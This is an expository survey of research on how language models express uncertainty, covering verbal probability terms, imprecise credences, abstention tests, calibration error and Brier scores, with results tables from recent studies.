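The numbers people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, partly because people give "unlikely" a lower number. A patient who reads in a model's reply that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the model's number for that word.

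In another test, the models turned a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's final number was 4.5 points from the original on average. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error that always answering 50 would be expected to give.

A model might read a word as people do and still use it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, estimated a value for each expression GPT-4o used in answering science questions, based on how often the answers containing it were correct:

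| Expression | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Value people give it |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The zero for "likely" is hard to believe and may come from a small number of answers. Treating any of these values as meanings is also a problem. If GPT-4o is right only 36% of the time when it writes "very likely", the phrase may still have its ordinary meaning and the model may be overconfident.

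In an earlier experiment that Petridis and colleagues describe, models interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when it came with a statement they took to be true than with one they took to be false. People do this too, but much less.

Petridis and colleagues didn't ask for a number for "I don't know", and it isn't obvious that there should be one. The number would be 50 if the phrase expresses an even split, but any single number would misrepresent it if it expresses suspended judgement or a vacuous credence.

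### Whether a model has credences

Several readings of an abstention assume that the model has credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. These researchers offer measurements as evidence, and many of them want models to report their confidence honestly, which makes sense only if models have confidence to report. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not detect them.

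Keeling and Street distinguish the view that a credence is a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour from the view that it is only a summary of someone's choices. They think researchers have the mental state in mind, because the researchers study a model's reports and answers instead of looking for consistent choices. The most promising argument that models have credences would then be that credences best explain what models can do. But a model might succeed at the same tasks by using statistical patterns in language.

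Researchers can train a *probe*, a separate program whose only input is a language model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones with better than chance accuracy, so the activity contains information about truth. But this information might not come in degrees, and the state that carries it might not be a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also succeed by detecting desires, if the model's desires correlated with the truth.

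Keeling and Street doubt each way of measuring confidence for a different reason. The software picks a model's words partly at random, so a model that states "75%" could have stated another figure. Asking many times helps, but how much the answers vary depends on settings the user controls. Keeling and Street suggest using the settings that leave the trained probabilities unchanged. This removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the spread of answers should match a credence. Token probabilities, as noted earlier, are about text rather than rivers.

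The experiments on Gemma supply part of what was missing in 2024, because they changed an internal quantity that comes in degrees and affects what the model does. They don't show that the quantity represents how probable an answer is rather than how ready the model is to give one.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

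- Accuracy: it should usually be right about things the model ought to know.
- Coherence: it should treat "A is longer than B" and "B is shorter than A" alike, and degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.
- Uniformity: it should work the same way for rivers as for arithmetic.
- Use: the model should rely on it in deciding what to write.

They look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting a person's credences depend on rewards. A model can't receive the winnings from a bet, and money may not be an incentive for it. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This reason has weakened as models have begun to carry out long tasks on their own.

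Meeting one condition isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that identified true statements about common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

The state that governs abstention does well on use, because altering it changes the reply. It does less well on accuracy, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3's internal activity just before the answer separated right choices from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Their experiments provide little evidence about uniformity or coherence, because all the questions came from one set of multiple-choice items.

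Coherence is the most useful condition for studying ignorance because researchers can check it without knowing the answer. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. If a model's internal state assigned each answer a probability of 0.5 however the question was worded, and the model relied on that state when it abstained, this would be some evidence that the model divides its credence equally between the two answers.

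But requiring degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability assumes that each credence is a single number. A model with a vacuous credence would have a range from 0 to 1 for both "even" and "odd", which Walley's rules for upper and lower probabilities allow. A probe that outputs one number per claim couldn't detect such a state, so a fair test would have to look for two numbers, a lower and an upper probability. If researchers found no state that treated "even" and "odd" as alternatives, the model might have no credence about the stars, or the probe might have missed the credence.

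## Telling no opinion from an even split in a language model

Researchers can ask a model for a lower and an upper probability instead of searching for them in its internal activity. If the model gives 50% as both numbers for the coin but 0% and 100% for the rivers, its replies distinguish an even split from no opinion. But the model may only have learned to write wide ranges about unfamiliar things, so researchers also need indirect tests, in which they vary the question or add information and see how the answer changes.

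### Asking for prices and ranges

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, wrote several prompts for this purpose. In one, the model gives the probability of each possible answer as a fair price, between 0 and 1 dollar, for a ticket that pays a dollar if that answer is correct. The prices must sum to exactly 1 dollar, and the software repeats the request until they do. The researchers then calculate the *entropy* of the prices, which they call a first-order score. It is 0 if one answer gets the whole dollar and highest if every answer gets an equal share. This score can't separate the coin from the rivers, because a model with no opinion must also make its prices sum to a dollar, and 50 cents each is the obvious way to do it.

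In another prompt, the researchers ask the model to give each answer a lower probability (the smallest plausible value) and an upper probability (the largest defensible value). The lower probabilities must not sum to more than 1. The researchers also build a credal set from several models, or several runs of one model, each of which gives a single probability for every answer. The lowest and highest probabilities for an answer become the ends of its range.

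To turn these ranges into a second-order score, Yang and colleagues use the largest gap between the lower and upper probability of any claim, including claims such as "the answer is B or C". Ten possible answers already allow 1,024 such claims, so for whole questions they use a limit that is easier to calculate. The imprecision is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. For two answers this is the same as Huber's measure, so single credences always score 0:

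| Lower probability of A | Lower probability of B | Imprecision score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The limit can overstate the imprecision when there are more than two answers. Suppose three models each assign 0 to a different one of three answers and 0.5 to each of the other two. Every answer then has a lower probability of 0, so the limit is 1, but the gap between the upper and lower probabilities is at most 0.5 for any claim.

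The score also leaves out the upper probabilities, which matters even with two answers. Suppose a model gives each river a range of 0 to 0.5. The two probabilities must sum to 1 and neither can exceed 0.5, so both must be exactly 0.5. This reply implies an even split, yet it gets the score for complete ignorance. The software checks only the lower probabilities, so it wouldn't detect the problem.

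Yang and colleagues also asked how *possible* each answer is, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully plausible. These numbers don't have to sum to 1, so a model can give both rivers a 1. But it should also give both heads and tails a 1, so this method doesn't distinguish the river question from the coin toss either.

### Letter puzzles

To test the scores, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini puzzles in which it had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then shifted the whole word by one position. They also put random letters of the output in lower case but ignored case when marking, so each puzzle had several right answers. More examples could help the model learn the rule, but not predict which letters would be in lower case.

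With 80 examples, the first-order score rose steadily as the chance of a lower-case letter increased from 0 to 50%. The imprecision scores from stated ranges and from repeated runs stayed mostly flat, while the one based on possibility moved somewhat. When the researchers then fixed the chance at 25% and added examples, the stated ranges shrank roughly in line with the model's errors, but the uncertainty implied by its plain stated confidence stayed high.

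This is the best evidence so far that a stated range can change with missing knowledge while remaining largely unaffected by randomness. Yang and colleagues don't report whether the first-order score stays the same when the number of examples changes, so the experiment shows only half of the separation between missing knowledge and randomness. The model also did the same kind of task throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that it would give a wider range for two unknown rivers than for a fair coin.

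"First-order" also has a different meaning in these experiments. Yang and colleagues define it as randomness that the model can't reduce, but in practice they study questions with several right answers. For example, they ask which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England and Wales among the options. The two hosted it together, so a model that divides its dollar evenly between them may know the facts. The coin case is different because only one of the two answers will turn out to be right.

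The rule that prices must sum to 1 dollar also doesn't fit ambiguous questions. If England and Wales are both correct, both tickets pay, and a well-informed buyer should offer nearly a dollar for each. The rule then forces the model to price the tickets too low. It makes sense only if the marker will accept only one of the two right answers.

Methods that use a model's answers to detect ambiguous questions can confuse ambiguity with ignorance. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) examined methods that ask for an answer under each reading of a question in *From Answers to Interpretations*. A model that lacks the facts may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity, or different guesses for two wordings of the same reading, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. Counting and grouping the readings without asking for answers detected ambiguous questions slightly better,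 scoring 63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

### Real questions

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted which of a model's answers were wrong. They drew 200 questions at a time from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, and from the unambiguous parts of two open-ended collections, MAQA and AmbigQA. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, averaged over five repeats. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

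| Model and questions | One stated confidence | Confidence after listing four guesses | Stated range | Range from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
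| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Asking GPT-5 for a range made almost no difference. The gain on MMLU-Pro, from 0.859 to 0.862, is smaller than the variation between repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more, from 0.733 to 0.786. Asking the model to list four guesses and then give a single confidence produced more than half of that gain, so some of it may come from making the model consider alternatives.

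A model can usefully predict its own errors without telling ignorance from an even split. For example, a model that answers "50%" about every pair of obscure rivers and "95%" about famous ones would predict its errors well, even though it uses single probabilities rather than ranges.

The researchers also compared the models' choices on AmbigQA with several decision rules. Maximin, which here means picking the answer with the highest lower probability, matched the choices best, ahead of picking the answer with the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. This fits the theory of imprecise credences, but a model that assesses the options after choosing one may give its choice the highest lower probability because it chose it. We also learn little from this result about complete ignorance, where both lower probabilities are 0 and maximin ranks the answers equally.

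### Answering only when no rival could be better

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* builds ranges by training instead of prompting. The researchers train several alternative sets of extra weights, called adapters, for one language model. Each adapter uses a different resampling of the same data and different settings, so the adapters represent several reasonable ways to train the model. An option's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the adapters give it.

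The model gives a single answer only if that option's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other option. Otherwise, it returns every option whose upper probability isn't below another option's lower probability. This is stricter than requiring the adapters to rank the same option first. Suppose one adapter gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Both rank A first, but A's lowest probability of 0.40 is below B's highest of 0.45. The model excludes C, whose highest probability is 0.30, and returns A and B.

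The researchers tested the rule on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to one option 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the models committed less often, but still did so 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 87% to 92% when the text was intact.

The rule would give the same output for the coin and the rivers, so only the range of the adapters' probabilities distinguishes the two cases. If every adapter gives heads and tails 0.5, neither beats the other and the model returns both. If the adapters' probabilities for "A is longer" range from 0.2 to 0.8, the model also returns both answers.

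A narrow range may not be evidence of knowledge either, because the adapters share one underlying model and one set of training data. If that model tends to pick whichever river comes first, every adapter may give that river 0.8, even though the model has no information about either river.

### Slight evidence

The earlier hint, which was 10% more likely if A is the longer river, gives another test. It should move a model with an even split only to about 52% in favor of A, and it may leave a model with a wide range of credences undecided.

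Many models may not be able to report such a small change. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to state 960 probabilities. It used only eight values, and 0.05 and 0.95 made up 70% of its answers. A model that rounds this heavily could say "50%" before and after the hint, whether it has an even split or no opinion. We could instead offer it a choice between equal bets on A and B, since even a slight hint should settle that choice for a model with an even split.

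Larger hints do change stated probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used short descriptions of scenes, each with a claim and an added sentence that makes the claim more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less so if we hear that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. In all 15 set-ups tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the stated probability moved in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average.

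Starting from 50%, a rise of 16 points is right for evidence that is about twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and a rise of 29 points is right for evidence that is nearly four times as likely. The added sentences are more than slight hints, but nobody knows how strong they are, so we can't tell whether the models moved too far.

The wording of the hint also mattered. When Jhang replaced "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that", the movement shrank by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. This seems reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. But in seven set-ups, the hearsay wording also led to more moves in the wrong direction, which caution alone wouldn't explain.

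Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. A 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma gave estimates whose spread was 13% narrower after a plain statement and 8% wider after hearsay. The spread seems to respond to the quality of the information, which a single stated probability can't show.

### A different list of answers

The principle of indifference gives "the marble is red" a probability of one half if the list has two answers and one third if it has three. If a model's answer changes in the same way, it is probably splitting its credence evenly among the options. A model with a vacuous credence should give red a range of 0 to 1 with either list.

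We can adapt this test to the rivers by splitting one of the answers:

- A is longer.
- B is longer by less than 100 kilometres.
- B is longer by at least 100 kilometres.

Swapping the names A and B still gives us a reason to assign A one half, so the longer list should make no difference. A model that drops to one third is counting options, and its earlier "50%" probably came from counting options too. We can use the coin as a check by splitting "tails" according to how a second fair coin lands. A competent model should still give heads one half.

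Few researchers have tested models on lists of answers the models know nothing about. The closest experiment is by Li and colleagues, who used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. They tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked about each label in a separate query.

A model that treated each of those queries as an even split would give every label one half, for a total of 1.5. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and Qwen's token probabilities to 0.71, so neither model was simply splitting yes and no evenly. We would expect this, since both had a text to judge by. But both models gave a label a different probability when it appeared in a list of three than in a yes-or-no query. The average difference was 0.09 for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen, which is enough to obscure a small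 effect of ignorance.

The experiment also suggests that models may not respond to lists as people do. People often find "not A" more likely when it is spelled out as "B or C". Both models instead gave "B or C" a probability 0.05 or 0.06 lower than "not A".

### A forced guess

Another test is to collect the questions a model answers with "I don't know" and ask them again without that option. If the model guesses right more often than chance, it had some relevant information.

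*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) applies this to true-or-false questions. Across six pairings of model and question set, the forced guesses were right 52.5% to 83.4% of the time. The researchers suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *α* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It should then be right on *α* + (1 − *α*)/2 of them, so *α* is twice the accuracy minus 1. This puts *α* between 5% and 67% for the individual pairings and at about 32% overall.

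A share of 32% corresponds to forced guesses that are right 66% of the time, but a model would also reach 66% if it knew none of the answers for certain and leaned the right way, with 66% confidence, on every question. Either way it had an opinion, so the abstentions didn't reflect complete ignorance or an even split. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether some guesses stay the same under every wording while others change.

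Guesses at chance level are harder to interpret, because a model with an even split and a model with no opinion should both be right about half the time on pairs of obscure rivers. Forcing a guess can reveal hidden knowledge, but it can't distinguish an even split from no opinion.

In *Second Guess* (2026), a model first picks one of four answers, then sees the question again with "I don't know" as a fifth option in a random position. *Second Guess* counts any change of answer as an abstention, even a change from one ordinary answer to another. An extra option isn't evidence about the question, so a model that switches probably had little basis for its first choice. But a model that knows a coin is fair could also switch between heads and tails.

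### A hint in the prompt

The test that comes closest to separating the coin from the rivers is to suggest an answer and see whether the model adopts it. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues introduced it in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). They reasoned that a model should accept a suggestion about a fact it hasn't learned, but not about something random.

The researchers first trained a small model on artificial questions with answers of 0 or 1. For some questions, they chose the answer at random once and then kept it, so the model could learn it, like the length of a river. For the others, they drew a new answer each time, like a coin toss. A marker in each question showed which kind it was. In their examples, the trained model initially gave both answers about the same probability for either kind of question. The researchers then put a copy of the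 question, with one of the answers, before the question itself. The model adopted the suggested answer for questions with a fixed answer, whether or not the suggestion was correct, and ignored it for questions whose answer was redrawn each time.

Ordinary text has no such markers. The researchers tested Meta's LLaMA models on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles too new to be in the training data. The word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is a matter of fact, whereas many words could follow "Vänern is". They took places where a small model was unsure and checked whether a larger one was confident. If it was, they counted the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge.

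The researchers then put each of the small model's likely next words into a copy of the text, placed that copy before the original, and measured how sure the model became. This measure distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty with a score of 0.61 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The small model's original uncertainty scored only 0.52 to 0.56. Without a special token marking the copy as a separate document, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.56. In another model family, Pythia, the method barely beat chance.

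The small model's internal activity predicted whether the larger model would be confident better than the small model's own uncertainty did. The researchers trained simple probes on this activity and compared only places where the small model was about equally unsure. For the smallest LLaMA, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia, while the model's own uncertainty scored 0.54. A model's internal activity can therefore differ between two cases even when its token probabilities are equally spread out in both. The scores exclude borderline cases, and accuracy fell from above 85% to about 75% in one test that included them.

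The larger model is an imperfect standard because it may be ignorant too, and a sentence that could continue in many ways is not quite the same as a coin toss. Even so, these experiments suggest that a model's activity contains information that its output probabilities alone don't show about whether there is a fact to learn.

The hint test doesn't settle which philosophical view describes the model, because it measures stability, which defenders of single credences can explain as easily as defenders of ranges can.

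Later work has mostly studied the effect of context in general. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compares the answers of three models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with no context, correct context and misleading context. When a model answers a question wrongly without context but correctly with the correct context, the researchers infer that it lacked the knowledge but could use outside information. The misleading context is an important control because a model that accepts any suggestion would pass the hint test on the rivers without representing its own ignorance.

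More information may not reduce uncertainty steadily. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) finds that uncertainty from lack of knowledge first rises as the prompt gains examples, probably because the model is unsure what the task is, and then falls sharply. Random errors in the examples also raised this uncertainty, whereas noise barely changed the ranges in Yang and colleagues' puzzles. The two studies measured different things in different models, but if uncertainty can rise before it falls, a test with only one or two hints could easily be misleading.

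### Known and unknown odds

A model's choices can also distinguish no opinion from an even split. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most models almost always chose the known urn, far more consistently than people typically do.

The models treated the urns differently, but this doesn't prove that they had imprecise credences. If a model assigns red a probability of one half in both urns, the two bets are equally good, and any bias toward the familiar one will determine its choice. A better test would raise the prize for the unknown urn slightly, say from 100 dollars to 105. A model that has an even split and chooses only by expected winnings should then switch to the unknown urn.

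The preference may also have little to do with belief. One of the methods for steering models towards sadness moved Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B closer to neutrality between the urns. Sadness is not evidence about the colour of the balls, so the change presumably came from the models' attitude to unknown odds.

### How the method of asking changes the numbers

All these tests assume that an answer moves because of the change under study, but it may move because of how the researchers ask. When Li and colleagues gave 480 pairs of statements, each a claim and its negation, to Qwen3.8-27B, its token probabilities favoured "no" for both statements in 196 pairs. Its stated probabilities rarely did this and more often favoured "yes" for both, which happened in 47 pairs. The model therefore seemed to give the two statements too little total probability or too much, depending on the measure.

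Asking a model about a claim and its negation together can hide its ignorance. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports an experiment in which Gemma estimated the chances of dice rolls. When the model considered an event and its negation in one prompt and could reason first, the two probabilities nearly always summed to 1. This made the estimates more accurate, but a model with no opinion that sees both "A is longer" and "A is not longer" may write 50% for each just so that they sum to 1.

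Asking a model for several estimates can itself change its answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared requests for several estimates with and without weights. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights must have altered the estimates themselves. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, asking for five weighted estimates reduced the number of extreme answers in every set-up, but in some set-ups it also made the answers respond much less to new information.

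Ranges built from repeated runs have a different weakness, because the resulting credal set can look imprecise even when the underlying probability is exactly one half. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four older models the same questions several times and found that answers varied most when their average was near one half. They suggest that a model may behave as if it estimated a probability from a few simulated samples. If it simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and applied Laplace's rule, its answers would miss one half by about 0.1 on average.

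A model's explicit answer can also conflict with what it writes in an open-ended reply. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. Asked for the probability that a particular worker had anxiety, the model chose the correct option, 11%, with a token probability of 99.96%. In an open-ended reply based on the same figures, it first picked anxiety as the most common condition, then calculated about 15% for burnout and 11% for anxiety.

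Even unrelated questions in the same prompt can change a model's answer. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that, on two tasks, models judging several items in one prompt changed 11% to 22% of their decisions when the items were grouped differently. Minor changes to the instructions or labels changed at most about 8%. If the coin question appears just before the river question, the model may repeat "50%" for that reason alone.

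### A short protocol

A test on the coin and the rivers should therefore use a new conversation for each question, several wordings, and both orders of the names. It also needs many pairs of obscure rivers whose lengths are in an atlas. The test should first force a guess for each pair, for example by telling the model that abstention counts as incorrect, as in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). If the guesses are right clearly more than half the time, the model has some information about these rivers, so they are unsuitable. If the model nearly always picks the river named first, its guesses reflect word order.

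The remaining tests compare the coin with the rivers:

| Test | Fair coin | Rivers, even split | Rivers, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for lower and upper probabilities | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Far apart, at most 0 and 1 |
| Split "tails" or "B is longer" into two answers | Heads stays at 0.5 | A stays at 0.5 | A keeps its range |
| Mention three earlier heads, or give a slight hint for A | Stays at 0.5 | Prefers a bet on A to an equal bet on B | Has no settled preference |
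| Offer each side of a bet in a separate conversation, to win 15 dollars or lose 10 | Accepts both | Accepts both | May refuse both |

In the betting test, the researchers have to choose the side of the bet, because a model that picked a side at random would gain on average even if it had no opinion about the rivers.

If a model states a range of 0 to 1 for the rivers but otherwise behaves as in the "even split" column, the range is probably a learned phrase. If its probability for A drops to one third when "B is longer" is split into two answers, its "50%" came from the number of options. If its probability for heads also drops to one third, the model has misunderstood the longer list, and the river result is uninformative.

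A model might answer "50%" about the rivers, accept both coin bets and refuse both river bets. It could have a wide range of probabilities, or it could have an even split but avoid unknown odds. The slight hint helps to distinguish these. Bets on A and B both have unknown odds, so a model with an even split should still choose A after the hint. If its choice keeps following the order of the names, a wide range becomes more likely. Researchers should first check that the model reliably chooses a known 52% chance over a known 50% chance in both orders, because otherwise the hint is too slight to affect its choices.

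The report about the countries each river crosses can then distinguish a wide range from a vacuous one. A model with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 should shift to about 0.43 to 0.92 after the report, while a vacuous credence should stay at 0 to 1 under ordinary updating. If a model gives 0 to 1 before the report and a narrower range after it, either its credence wasn't vacuous or it uses a different rule for learning. If a model doesn't give even a range and shows no settled preference between bets on the rivers, it might have a vacuous credence or no credence at all, and none of these tests can tell which.

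## Calibration of stated numbers and of abstentions

To evaluate a model's uncertainty, researchers usually ask it many questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each reply, and check how often it was right. An early source for this method is *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. *Calibration error* measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 80 answers, of which 64 are right, and 60% confidence in another 20, of which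 12 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.08.

A model can have zero calibration error without answering any question correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose answers are always wrong and whose stated confidence is always 0%. A model with the same stated confidence whose answers are always right has the largest possible calibration error.

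### The Brier score and its three parts

Pettigrew's version of the Brier score adds up the squared differences between credence and truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) for both answers to a question. Evaluations of language models usually score only one claim per question and average over the questions, so a credence of 0.5 in each answer scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

This score rewards honesty. If someone has a credence of *p* in a claim and states *c*, their expected score is

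*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated number *c*, and the second is zero only if *c* equals the credence *p*, so stating one's actual credence gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. With a credence of 0.7, for example, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. The gap without squaring doesn't have this property. With the same credence, the expected gap is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1, so exaggerating improves the expected score.

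If we group the claims by stated probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

- Calibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and the share of true claims in it.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in a group and the share in the whole set. It is high if the forecaster separates likely claims from unlikely ones.
- Base uncertainty is the share of true claims in the whole set times the share of false ones. It is highest, at 0.25, if half the claims are true.

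The score equals calibration plus base uncertainty minus resolution. In the table, three forecasters judge the same 100 claims, 50 of which are true. The second and third each sort the claims into two groups of 50, one with 40 true claims and the other with 10.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
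| 80% for one group, 20% for the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% for one group, 0% for the other | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the claims. The last sorts the claims as well as the second but exaggerates, which worsens its score by 0.04.

### Coins and rivers get the same score

Suppose a model answers "50%" to 100 questions about whether a fair coin will land heads and to 100 questions about whether one obscure river is longer than another. The coin lands heads 50 times, and the researchers have ordered the names so that the first river is longer in 50 of the pairs. The model has no calibration error on either set. Its Brier score is 0.25 on both, because the squared difference between its answer and the outcome (0 or 1) is always 0.5².

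Base uncertainty is 0.25 for both the coins and the rivers because it depends only on how many of the claims are true, not on whether anyone could have known which. Nobody could have done better on the coins before the tosses, but anyone with an atlas would have scored 0 on the rivers. Comparing the model's score with that of a better-informed forecaster shows how much there was to know, but not whether the model treats the two sets differently. The model could give equal credence to both answers on every question, have no opinion about the rivers, or write "50%" whenever it is stuck.

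No other score that depends only on the stated number and the outcome would help, since both can be the same for the coin and the rivers. Training on such a score doesn't reward a model for learning the difference either, because "50%" is the best reply in both cases.

The zero calibration error on the rivers also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose they ask whether each of 100 obscure rivers is longer than 300 kilometres, and 80 are. A model that gives "50%" every time has a calibration error of 0.3, though it had no information that the list contained so many long rivers. If the researchers instead toss a coin for each river to decide whether to ask if it is "longer than 300 kilometres" or "at most 300 kilometres", about half the claims will be true and the error will be close to zero. Randomising the wording this way makes "50%" roughly calibrated on any large set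 of questions, however much evidence is available about the answers.

Always saying "50%" is better than being confident without good reason. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested models on predicting users' next "likes" in data from Luxembourg. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 53.6% of the time, but its token probabilities were nearly as high for wrong predictions as for right ones. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning every prediction a probability of 50%.

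### How well calibrated recent models are

A model that rates its own answers assigns a probability to the claim "this answer is right". A model that is right 76% of the time could give 76% for every answer. It would then have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. The table compares this baseline with results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026) for six models.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
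|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but Opus improved about twice as much on the baseline of always stating the same number, so its numbers better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched this baseline, and Flash-Lite did much worse. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

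Calibration also varies with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence on five levels. The lowest calibration errors were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, which filled only 41% of the gaps correctly. These are averages, and the error differs greatly between levels. At the highest level, where users are most likely to rely on the answer, it was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

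Later models are not always better at this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, with an average of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. When the evidence was harder to find, it still gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 81.4% of those were right. If nearly every answer has the same confidence, a user can't use it to tell which fifth or so are wrong. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more.

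The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from mathematical research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving. It put its chance of success at 61.7% on average but succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by saying 10%.

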